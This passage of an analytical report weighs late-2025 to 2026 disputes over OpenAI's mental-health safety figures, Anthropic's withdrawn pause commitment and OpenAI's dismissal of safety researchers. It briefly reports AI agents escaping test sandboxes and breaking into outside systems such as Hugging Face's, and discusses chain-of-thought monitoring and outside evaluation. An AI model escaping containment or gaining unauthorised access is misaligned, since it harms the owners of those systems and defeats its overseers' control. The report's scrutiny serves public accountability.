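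A second set of figures would help, but a fall in the share of users flagged as distressed would not prove that the risks had fallen. Distressed users could have left, millions of new users could have joined just for help with homework, or OpenAI could have changed its detection methods. The company warned that future measurements might not be directly comparable. It could avoid that last problem by running its October detection system on a sample of conversations from earlier in the year, if it still had them.

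### How OpenAI measured ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI did publish before-and-after figures for the model's answers. With help from more than 170 clinicians, it developed guides to good and bad responses, trained an updated version of its GPT-5 model to follow them, and measured the results in three ways:

| Area | Undesired responses in live use, compared with GPT-5 of 15 August | Undesired responses as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Score on OpenAI's automated test, previous GPT-5 to new |
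|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% fewer | 39% fewer | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% fewer | 52% fewer | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% fewer | 42% fewer | 50% to 97% |

These results are evidence that ChatGPT was responding better. The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses, and their judgements showed an improvement, as the automated scores did. But by their count, the new model still gave roughly half to three-fifths as many undesired responses in difficult conversations as GPT-4o, the model that many of the complaints were about. The clinicians also agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of responses.

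The automated scores probably overstate the improvement. In an addendum to its report on GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that it had built the new tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. If two equally good models each failed one difficult conversation in ten, and their failures were unrelated, then on a test made up only of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second about 90%. A similar effect may explain part of the jump from 27% to 92%. It could explain less of the gain on the suicide test, where the previous model already scored 77%.

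The results from live use don't have this flaw, but OpenAI did not publish the rates behind them, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% of responses to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. OpenAI also defined a good answer, trained the model to meet that definition and then graded the model by it. Any developer has to do something similar. The score is a useful measure of how well the model meets the definition, but whether meeting it keeps people safe is a medical question.

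One of OpenAI's sample conversations involves a user who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. ChatGPT tells him kindly that nothing can do this and suggests that he talk to a doctor or a friend. A real person might take the advice, or might ignore it and start a new conversation. Harm can also build up over months even if no single answer breaks the guide. A hospital that trained its staff in a new suicide-prevention procedure would check that they were following it and also count the deaths. OpenAI could similarly give an update to some users before others and compare how often each group later showed signs of a crisis.

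Altman's statement was probably true in the weaker sense, because one of OpenAI's charts dates the improved model to 3 October, before he wrote his post. OpenAI had much less evidence to support relaxing the rules. It wrote on 27 October that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. Altman had therefore announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica before the company routinely tested for the risk that, by Adler's account, had led it to ban erotica in 2021.

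### What became of the adult content plan

OpenAI did not launch the feature in December. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that the company postponed the plan twice. Slashdot's *OpenAI Abandons ChatGPT's Erotic Mode* (2026) repeats a *Wall Street Journal* report that one of OpenAI's outside advisers warned at a heated meeting in January 2026 that the company might be developing a "sexy suicide coach".

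Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, had also opposed the plan, and the company later dismissed her. According to Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, OpenAI said the reason was an allegation of sex discrimination, which she denies.

*OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reported that OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely in March 2026. The company told the *Financial Times* that it wanted to do long-term research first because there was no hard data on how intimate conversations with AI affect people, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026). There were also business considerations. Investors saw a large risk for a small return, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), and OpenAI was dropping other side projects at the time. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção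 de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that in September 2026 there was still no launch date and the old limits applied.

OpenAI's explanation came close to conceding Adler's point. In October 2025 its chief executive said the company could safely relax its restrictions, but five months later the company said it lacked data on one of the main risks of doing so. This suggests that he announced erotica without knowing how it would affect users, though it does not show that he was wrong about psychosis or suicide, since the research was to be about sexual conversations and emotional attachment.

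### New safeguards and the lawsuits

In a 2026 update on its mental health work, OpenAI described new tests that simulate long conversations, the setting in which several of the worst reported cases developed. On 18 August, it launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17 with tighter limits on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. A company can reasonably set stricter rules for children even if its product is acceptable for adults, so Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, goes too far in calling the launch an admission that OpenAI knowingly gives adults a harmful product.

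The lawsuits began before Altman's post. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that the company blocks requests for copyrighted material but had chosen not to block conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Seven more suits followed in November, Fortune (2025) reported. In February 2026 a California court consolidated twelve cases, and the plaintiffs claim, among other things, that OpenAI released ChatGPT without adequate safety testing, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

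OpenAI denied the Raines' allegations and said that, to the extent anything could be called a cause of the harm, Adam's misuse or unforeseeable use of ChatGPT had contributed to it, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI promised to start with the facts and make its case respectfully. A legal commentary on Mondaq noted that the court in the Raine case had not yet decided whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it had caused the death.

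The conversations in the Raine case took place before the October update, so the case cannot test Altman's statement. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April, filed a more relevant suit in October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT drew him into increasingly dark conversations about philosophy from January 2026, and that OpenAI alerted nobody after he brought up suicide, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). The family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) expect the case to join the coordinated proceeding.

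If the logs support the family's account, ChatGPT failed at something OpenAI said it had improved. But one failure would not refute a 65% reduction. Even if only one in 10,000 of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week received a dangerous response, that would be 120 people a week.

The improvements in OpenAI's October figures were in GPT-5, but another lawsuit concerns GPT-4o. The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o helped her stop taking her medication before she died in February 2026. OpenAI's spokesperson called her death heartbreaking and said she had used a model that the company has since discontinued, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. But OpenAI did not remove GPT-4o from the consumer app until 13 February, the day after she reportedly died and four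 months after Altman's post. For people using older models, OpenAI relied on a system that passed sensitive conversations to a safer model, and a question about epilepsy drugs might not have triggered it.

Some chat logs are also at issue in federal lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI had closed the shooter's first account in June 2025 for violent content but did not tell the police, because it judged the risk was not imminent and credible. The shooter then opened a second account. Altman later expressed regret that nobody had alerted the authorities, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI said in April that it had since improved ChatGPT's responses to signs of distress and its detection of people who return after a ban, as Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge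 shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reported.

OpenAI asked the court to keep the conversations sealed, partly to protect the Canadian police investigation. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the plaintiffs' complaints made public with limited redactions. She called ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems "a central issue". Any conversations from after October 2025 would show how the updated system treated one very troubled user. OpenAI's internal test results would show more about how it treated other users. The plaintiffs in the coordinated cases can ask the court to order the company to produce those results, including any it had on the day Altman wrote his post.

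## Anthropic's scaling policy and the staff who left in 2026

Most of the allegations so far concern OpenAI. Anthropic's founders worked there before starting their own company in 2021, and they said they wanted it to put safety first, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. Staff who left in 2026 have questioned whether Anthropic still does. Outsiders can most easily check the complaint about a promise to pause, which Anthropic made in 2023 and withdrew in February 2026.

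### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, before any other company had a framework of this kind. The policy required stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model gained a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, expecting to know more by the time its models needed them.

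In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called its commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. It would stop scaling up its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could build them faster than it could make them safe by its own standards. The rules would have meant little if Anthropic could go ahead without the safeguards. The company also said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally", which most readers would take to mean regardless of what competitors did.

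The pledge came with two qualifications. In the opening lines of version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) said that the framework would "evolve over time". The second qualification was an exception, whose history Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and Anthropic's AI could help to stop it. Version 2.0, in October 2024, greatly widened the exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

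Anthropic put the wider exception in a footnote. In May 2025, it still described the policy at the front of version 2.2 as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic made other changes before 2026, and listed them in its changelog. In version 2.0 it extended one of the intervals between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left teams too little time for thorough tests. It also added a danger threshold for models that can speed up AI research. In version 2.1 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below.

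In version 2.2 of its scaling policy, Anthropic stated that its ASL-3 security standard did not cover sophisticated insiders. It published that version in the same month that it first put ASL-3 safeguards into use, so a critic could suspect it of weakening the standard just before having to meet it. But Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, whereas at OpenAI it was a former employee who raised the possibility, in Senate testimony, that engineers could steal a model.

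### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic removed the language about pausing and divided its safeguards into those it would maintain whatever its competitors did and those it recommended for the whole industry. It kept ASL-3 protections in the first group and put security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model in the second. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

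Its main argument was that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in its announcement:

- It could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. By the time a long laboratory trial was over, more powerful models were available.
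- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate was against regulation.
- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

The company could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them. It said it had rejected that option because it would have undermined the policy's intent.

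Williams and Freund also argue that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work. This is a good argument for changing the policy, but it is also a reason to have doubted the old promise, since Anthropic itself judged when the promise applied.

Some of the pledge survives in an appendix. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If its competitors all have strong safety measures, it will also delay when necessary to match them. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress,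 at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

That definition replaced two thresholds for AI research with one. A model would have met the lower of the old thresholds if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the company would then have had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic now recommends that the industry make a similar argument but does not promise to make one itself.

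In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. It also promised a public list of safety goals, though it said these were not hard commitments. Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic has continued to revise the policy, which had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

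The new policy probably has limited legal force. Anthropic meets its duties under California's SB 53 through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Breaking a promise that appears only in the RSP might therefore not be illegal, although making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk still could be.

### People who relied on the pledge

Comparing the two texts confirms that Anthropic withdrew the pledge. It did so openly, publishing the new version and its reasons on the day the policy took effect. As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic had not yet had to act on the pledge when it withdrew it. The company wrote that it had not yet had to pause while less careful competitors went ahead, and Williams and Freund found that it had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

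People who had acted on the promise still had grounds for complaint. The blogger Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change "broke promises that many people relied upon when making important decisions". A researcher may have turned down another lab because Anthropic said it would stop if it had to. Sukheja reports in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. The twelve former OpenAI employees made a similar complaint about nonprofit control, which they said had attracted them to OpenAI.

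Anthropic can reply that the commitment was always conditional. That reply is weaker for staff who joined in 2023, when the exception covered only emergencies, than for those who joined in 2025. Even in 2025, a reader had to find a footnote to learn that a competitor's carelessness could release Anthropic from its "public commitment". Williams and Freund write that the company gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. From October 2024, then, Anthropic overstated how firm its promise was. No public evidence shows that it made the promise in 2023 without meaning to keep it.

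Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the new version more favourably than they had at first. They thought Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why, and that the last option was the most honest. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. But they also think the public lost something, because a pause by a leading lab would have alarmed governments, and a report admitting that the risk is too high will not have the same effect when the company releases the model anyway.

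Anthropic's later conduct complicates its argument that it can't slow down alone. By the end of 2026 it had brought in outside evaluators, delayed the first stage of training for its next frontier model and moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Zarkesh describes all three steps as unilateral sacrifices. They show that the company still makes sacrifices for safety and can slow down without a guarantee that others will follow, though a delay it chooses is easier to accept than one of unknown length that its own rules require.

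### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024, dated his open letter 26 November 2026 and updated it on 1 December. He wrote that he was no longer confident the world was better off because Anthropic existed.

Zarkesh argues that staff who believe Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromises on safety. Trusting the competitors more would weaken the case for racing them, so in his view the company has an incentive to think badly of them. He thinks the same incentive affects individuals, because people who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful.

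By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) as desirable. The letter does not quote or date any public statement that Anthropic would not accelerate the frontier, which would be a misstatement if Anthropic was accelerating it at the time. Vox was already reporting in 2023 that Anthropic thought safety work required building advanced models.

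He says Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier itself, giving Chinese developers models to learn from, and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. The Chinese developers learn through "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

No document can show how fast other labs would have moved without Anthropic, but the company's own account of its influence gives some support to the claim that it sped them up. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to its own within months of the first RSP. Amodei calls this a race to the top, and says rivals take an interest in a good practice once job candidates cite it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. Competitors that respond this quickly to Anthropic's safety policies have at least as much reason to respond to its models.

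Zarkesh also says that safety policies gave way under competitive pressure. His examples are the withdrawal of the pause commitment and Anthropic's reversal of a decision to end "zero data retention", an arrangement under which it does not store what a business customer sends to its models. Stored records can help a company find past misuse, which is presumably why he counts the reversal as a loss for safety. Anyone can check that the policy changed, but showing that competition was the reason would require internal evidence.

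He had worked at Anthropic for almost two years, so he could see how colleagues talked about competitors, but he cites no meeting or message. His judgement is also partly based on later conversations with hundreds of people outside the company, after which he came to think he had been too hard on Sam Altman, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese report based on *Business Insider*. He praised OpenAI for publishing figures on how well its models predict text, which labs usually guard and which could help them agree on a pace. He acknowledged that OpenAI might favour a limit based on those figures because it suited the company.

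Anthropic does not appear to have answered the letter. In a blog post of 30 November, Amodei defended the company's use of peer pressure on competitors, but he was not replying to Zarkesh, who criticised him for giving OpenAI's disclosure only one sentence.

Amodei had replied in detail that autumn to another critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had listed nine actions that he thought undermined Anthropic's commitment to safety. They included version 3.0, a draft federal bill that would have overridden much state law on AI, and the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions, such as supporting California's SB 53, delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Both lists can be accurate, but the remark about second place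 supports Zarkesh more than any other item on them, because a company with that view would have struggled to keep a promise to stop while others went ahead.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press article in Fortune. Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press. Anthropic had recently said that it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

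Coxon worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years in total, though Fortune's headline attributed all three to Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he forfeited his Anthropic equity by leaving after four months, because staff must stay for six before their shares vest. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he had criticised just as harshly, so neither holding gave him a financial reason to speak out.

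He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that it would in the future, because a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". He spent four months on the early stages of training and might not have seen compromises elsewhere in the company, so his statement is limited evidence that there were none. But because he reported seeing none, his resignation can't serve as evidence that Anthropic had compromised safety.

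Coxon made one claim about honesty. Many executives and senior researchers, he wrote, choose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press but voice their fears in private, according to a Turkish translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. An executive who told reporters that the risk was small and colleagues that it was large would be making a misstatement. Coxon named nobody and provided no quotes, so the claim can't be checked as it stands. It also fits Anthropic poorly, since Amodei has warned of catastrophe in public for years. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, replied to Coxon with an estimate that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is above 10%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

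Coxon also thought that many people at OpenAI had not taken the dangers to heart, while those at Anthropic understood them but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. Like Zarkesh, he described "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, Axios reported. Zarkesh wrote more than two months later and may have read Coxon's remarks, so the two accounts may not be independent. They agree on the company's mood, and Mrinank Sharma's letter of February 2026 supports them. Sharma wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Global News, though he was also proud of his work there.

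### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October 2026, Coxon testified to the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. Menin was promoting bills that would let people harmed by AI sue developers in some circumstances, require outside validation of some systems before anyone used them in the city, and give whistleblowers a share of any fines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after her office warned it could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*.

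According to The Indian Express, Coxon told the council that the companies run on a start-up mindset of "Move fast, break things, fix them later" and that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. The first remark is about conduct, but he gave no example that anyone could check. The second is a forecast, and it is more pessimistic than is typical in his field. In a 2022 survey cited by Fortune, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of humanity losing control, leading to extinction or something similarly bad, at 10%. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the survey is a poor guide to what researchers think now. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* pointed out that Coxon did not claim that today's systems threaten civilisation.

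He also said, "We do not know how to control any AI system yet." OpenAI's representative, Morgan Dwyer, told the same hearing that companies should not train a model unless they can make an "extremely strong case" that it will stay under human control. If Coxon is right, no company can make that case. But Dwyer was describing what companies should do, as Altman had when he told the Senate that testing was vital. Dwyer did not claim that OpenAI had made such a case.

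Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, represented the company by video. He welcomed "smart regulation", said that state and local governments had a part to play, and told the council that "getting this wrong has real consequences". Neither The Indian Express nor The Business Times reported that he was under oath, so his remarks can't be treated as sworn testimony. The remarks they quoted do not address Coxon's account of the company or the pause commitment, and do not contradict the former employees' allegations.

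### Which claims allege misstatement

Most of what the former employees said was about strategy or the future:

| Claim | What kind of claim it is | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause (Zarkesh) | A broken promise | Confirmed that it dropped the commitment; disputed how binding it was |
| Anthropic kept zero data retention for competitive reasons (Zarkesh) | A safety policy weakened | Outsiders can check the reversal but not the motive |
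| Anthropic sped up the race and hindered cooperation (Zarkesh) | Bad strategy | Depends on what competitors would otherwise have done |
| Executives play down their fears in the press (Coxon) | Misstatement | Uncheckable without names or messages |
| The labs are gambling with people's lives (Coxon) | A judgement about acceptable risk | Depends on the size of the risk and who may accept it |
| Humanity will probably lose control of AI (Coxon) | A prediction | No present record could settle it |

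Zarkesh used Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment as an example of principles yielding to competition. He did not accuse the company of lying about the commitment. Anthropic admits the central fact, since it gave the behaviour of other developers as its main reason, but it disagrees with Zarkesh about whether the withdrawal was right.

### The test incidents of 2026

Outsiders can check more of the dispute over Anthropic's own models. In July 2026 the company disclosed that models had broken out of their test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic and OpenAI made similar announcements about a week apart, and both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, according to Fortune. The disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour because it revealed something embarrassing that outsiders might never have connected with the company's tests.

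In a letter to Congress, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence that its models had the wrong goals. A badly configured test can explain how a model reached the internet, but not why it then broke into someone else's computers. Anthropic later walked the letter back, according to Calvin's list as Zvi reproduces it. This suggests that the company had stated its conclusion more confidently than it could defend, but it does not establish that anyone there knew the letter was wrong.

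On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar had also questioned the company about the incidents, and it replied two weeks later. On 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and wrote that Anthropic had not released the logs he had asked for or fully answered most of his questions. One was how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised container, or sandbox.

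Anthropic may have good reasons to withhold the logs, which could reveal weaknesses in its own systems or those of other organisations. It could still give Casar a number, and an outside evaluator with access to the logs could confirm the number.

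## Outside evaluators and three dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

An evaluator can check a lab's logs only if the lab allows it. On 12 September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). About three weeks later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and two of them said the company had objected to their contact with outside safety groups.

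### The Hugging Face inquiry and OpenAI's assurances

After OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examine its internal records of the attack. The researchers published their report in late August and called the investigation "brief".

The outside evaluators first had two days on site, and OpenAI later invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having much worse judgement than human researchers. Their report is still better evidence than OpenAI's word alone, but they could easily have missed something.

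Altman's pledge promised evaluators much more access than that, though "employee-like" is a loose term, since a new recruit and a head of research have different access and neither can open every file. In October METR said that when it tests unreleased models, its staff would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Senator Blumenthal had written a letter in September about alleged limits to independent auditing.

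OpenAI gave a different assurance on 5 October, when Morgan Dwyer told the New York City Council that the company protects staff who report safety concerns. It had dismissed the three researchers the week before. If it dismissed them for raising such concerns, the assurance was false, whether or not Dwyer knew the reason.

### What the researchers say happened

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood inquiry. He wrote on X that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him was the way he had communicated with METR, and that it gave no details of what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduced.

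Korbak suspected another reason. For months he had warned that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and people or other software can check this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. Researchers call a model "monitorable" if such checks work. Korbak knows first-hand what he was told in the meeting, but his belief about the real motive is an inference.

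Mikita Balesni had also helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that, according to the researchers' joint letter, he was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable and had taken care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". He said OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

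Jasmine Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up, and in July more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies had signed an open letter calling for it. She gave a different account of her dismissal, saying OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards. In their letter disputing the dismissals, the three added that she had clicked on a sensitive email by accident and had told an executive, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

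All three had recently expressed alarm in public. Zvi Mowshowitz collected their posts, including one in which Balesni put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. In another, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. That post counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour because it shows that the company had tolerated his open criticism, though it doesn't show that the tolerance lasted.

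### The joint letter

The three posted their letter on 8 October. They addressed it to OpenAI's board members and to its Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They made three main recommendations:

- OpenAI must keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors and not use the dismissals as a pretext for ending those partnerships.
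- It must preserve the monitorability of frontier models.
- It must continue to support open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere.

They also asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". They feared that the company's internal and external statements about the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

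The researchers wrote that they had communicated with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members" and the company's top executives, and that they did not believe they had exceeded their mandate. They also denied being the source of an article in The Information about new OpenAI model designs that would be harder to monitor.

Their claim about coordination is specific enough to check, since the directors and executives concerned would know whether it is true. Their claim that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" is more ambiguous. Staff can follow working norms and still break a written policy that nobody enforces, so the claim doesn't rule out the breach that OpenAI alleges.

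### OpenAI's account

In its first comment, OpenAI did not name the three employees. A spokesperson told the *Wall Street Journal* that an investigation had confirmed they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns. It later told NPR that the three had violated policies "more than once", according to KJZZ, though the reported wording does not make clear whether this applied to each employee or to the group as a whole.

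On 9 October OpenAI published a note from its research leaders, who wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They said OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private and did not think a public exchange would resolve anything. They said they were deeply sad about the outcome and had appreciated the three researchers' work and willingness to challenge ideas.

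The research leaders denied retaliation, saying, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." They added that OpenAI would continue to be extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes, which implies that they did not see the dismissed employees' actions that way.

An internal memo, which OpenAI said it had shared with staff the day before the researchers went public, "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. The public note was less definite about monitorability. The three had written that OpenAI must preserve it, whereas the research leaders wrote that doing so "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". A company can support such a commitment without promising to keep its own models monitorable if competitors don't. In February, Anthropic similarly separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for everyone. OpenAI did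 say it was investing heavily in the research, and pointed to tests it had published.

### What is agreed and what is disputed

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and accused them of mishandling information, and that Korbak and Balesni had dealings with outside safety groups. Both also say they want outside evaluators at the company and open debate about safety. Wang does not deny that she had access to the executive's inbox, so her own account gives some support to OpenAI's claim that the case involved more than contact with an evaluator.

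The main disagreements are these:

| Question | The researchers | OpenAI | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they break the rules? | They acted within the norms of the time | They broke clear policies more than once | The written policies, and logs of what each person opened and sent |
| Did they disclose secrets? | Balesni says he never shared intellectual property, and all three deny being The Information's source | They mishandled sensitive information, which it has not described | The messages and documents they sent to outsiders |
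| Had managers approved the contact? | Board members and top executives knew of it | Its note of 9 October did not address this | Emails with those directors and executives |
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | For their safety work or their contact with outsiders | For a breach of trust, not for speaking out | The investigation file, including who opened it, when and why |

OpenAI holds most of this evidence, but METR should have its side of the correspondence with Korbak, which could show whether he sent anything he should not have. METR declined to comment on the dismissals and may be bound by confidentiality terms. Other parts of the dispute, especially how the investigation began, cannot be checked without OpenAI's records.

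OpenAI has a fair reason not to publish the details, which could expose company secrets or harm the three people it dismissed. But privacy is a poor reason to withhold the details from those three. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three directly with any specific concerns and predicted that it would not. If Korbak's account is right, OpenAI gave him no details even in person.

### How a breach and a retaliatory motive can coexist

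Suppose Northfield, the invented lab from earlier, forbids staff to send internal documents to outsiders without written approval. Twenty researchers do it anyway, because their managers never object. One of them criticises Northfield in public. The company then searches her email, finds the documents and dismisses her for breaking the policy. The stated reason is accurate, but if she had kept quiet, Northfield would not have searched her email or would have let her off with a warning.

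A company may also dismiss an outspoken researcher solely because she gave a competitor the design of an unreleased model. Her criticism doesn't make the dismissal retaliation, even if her managers are glad to see her go.

Neither proof of a breach nor proof that executives disliked the three researchers' views would therefore settle whether OpenAI retaliated. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other staff for similar conduct. If similar breaches had led it to dismiss people with no history of criticism, its account would be much stronger. The researchers' account would be much stronger if others had done the same things and only received a reminder about the policy.

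The order of events also matters, because an investigation that began with an alert about unusual file access would look very different from one that began after a complaint about somebody's posts. A search for the source of The Information's article could also explain why OpenAI simultaneously examined several people who worked on monitorability, though OpenAI has not given this as the reason.

Some former staff see a pattern. Girish Sastry, who had signed the brief in Musk's lawsuit, wrote that OpenAI "throws around vague explanations" and expects people to forget. Mowshowitz recalled Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 but noted a difference, which is that Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly which action it fired him for. That dismissal is also disputed, so it adds only a little to the case for retaliation here.

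The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI has made a serious accusation against three named people without saying what they did, so outsiders have little reason to accept it. The researchers have given more detail, but they are describing their own conduct and cannot know everything the investigators found. Three cases cannot establish Wang's claim that anyone who works closely with outside safety groups "could be next", although employees may reasonably act on that fear.

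California's whistleblower protections probably don't cover conversations with METR, though they might cover Korbak's internal warnings.

### The agreements of November 2026

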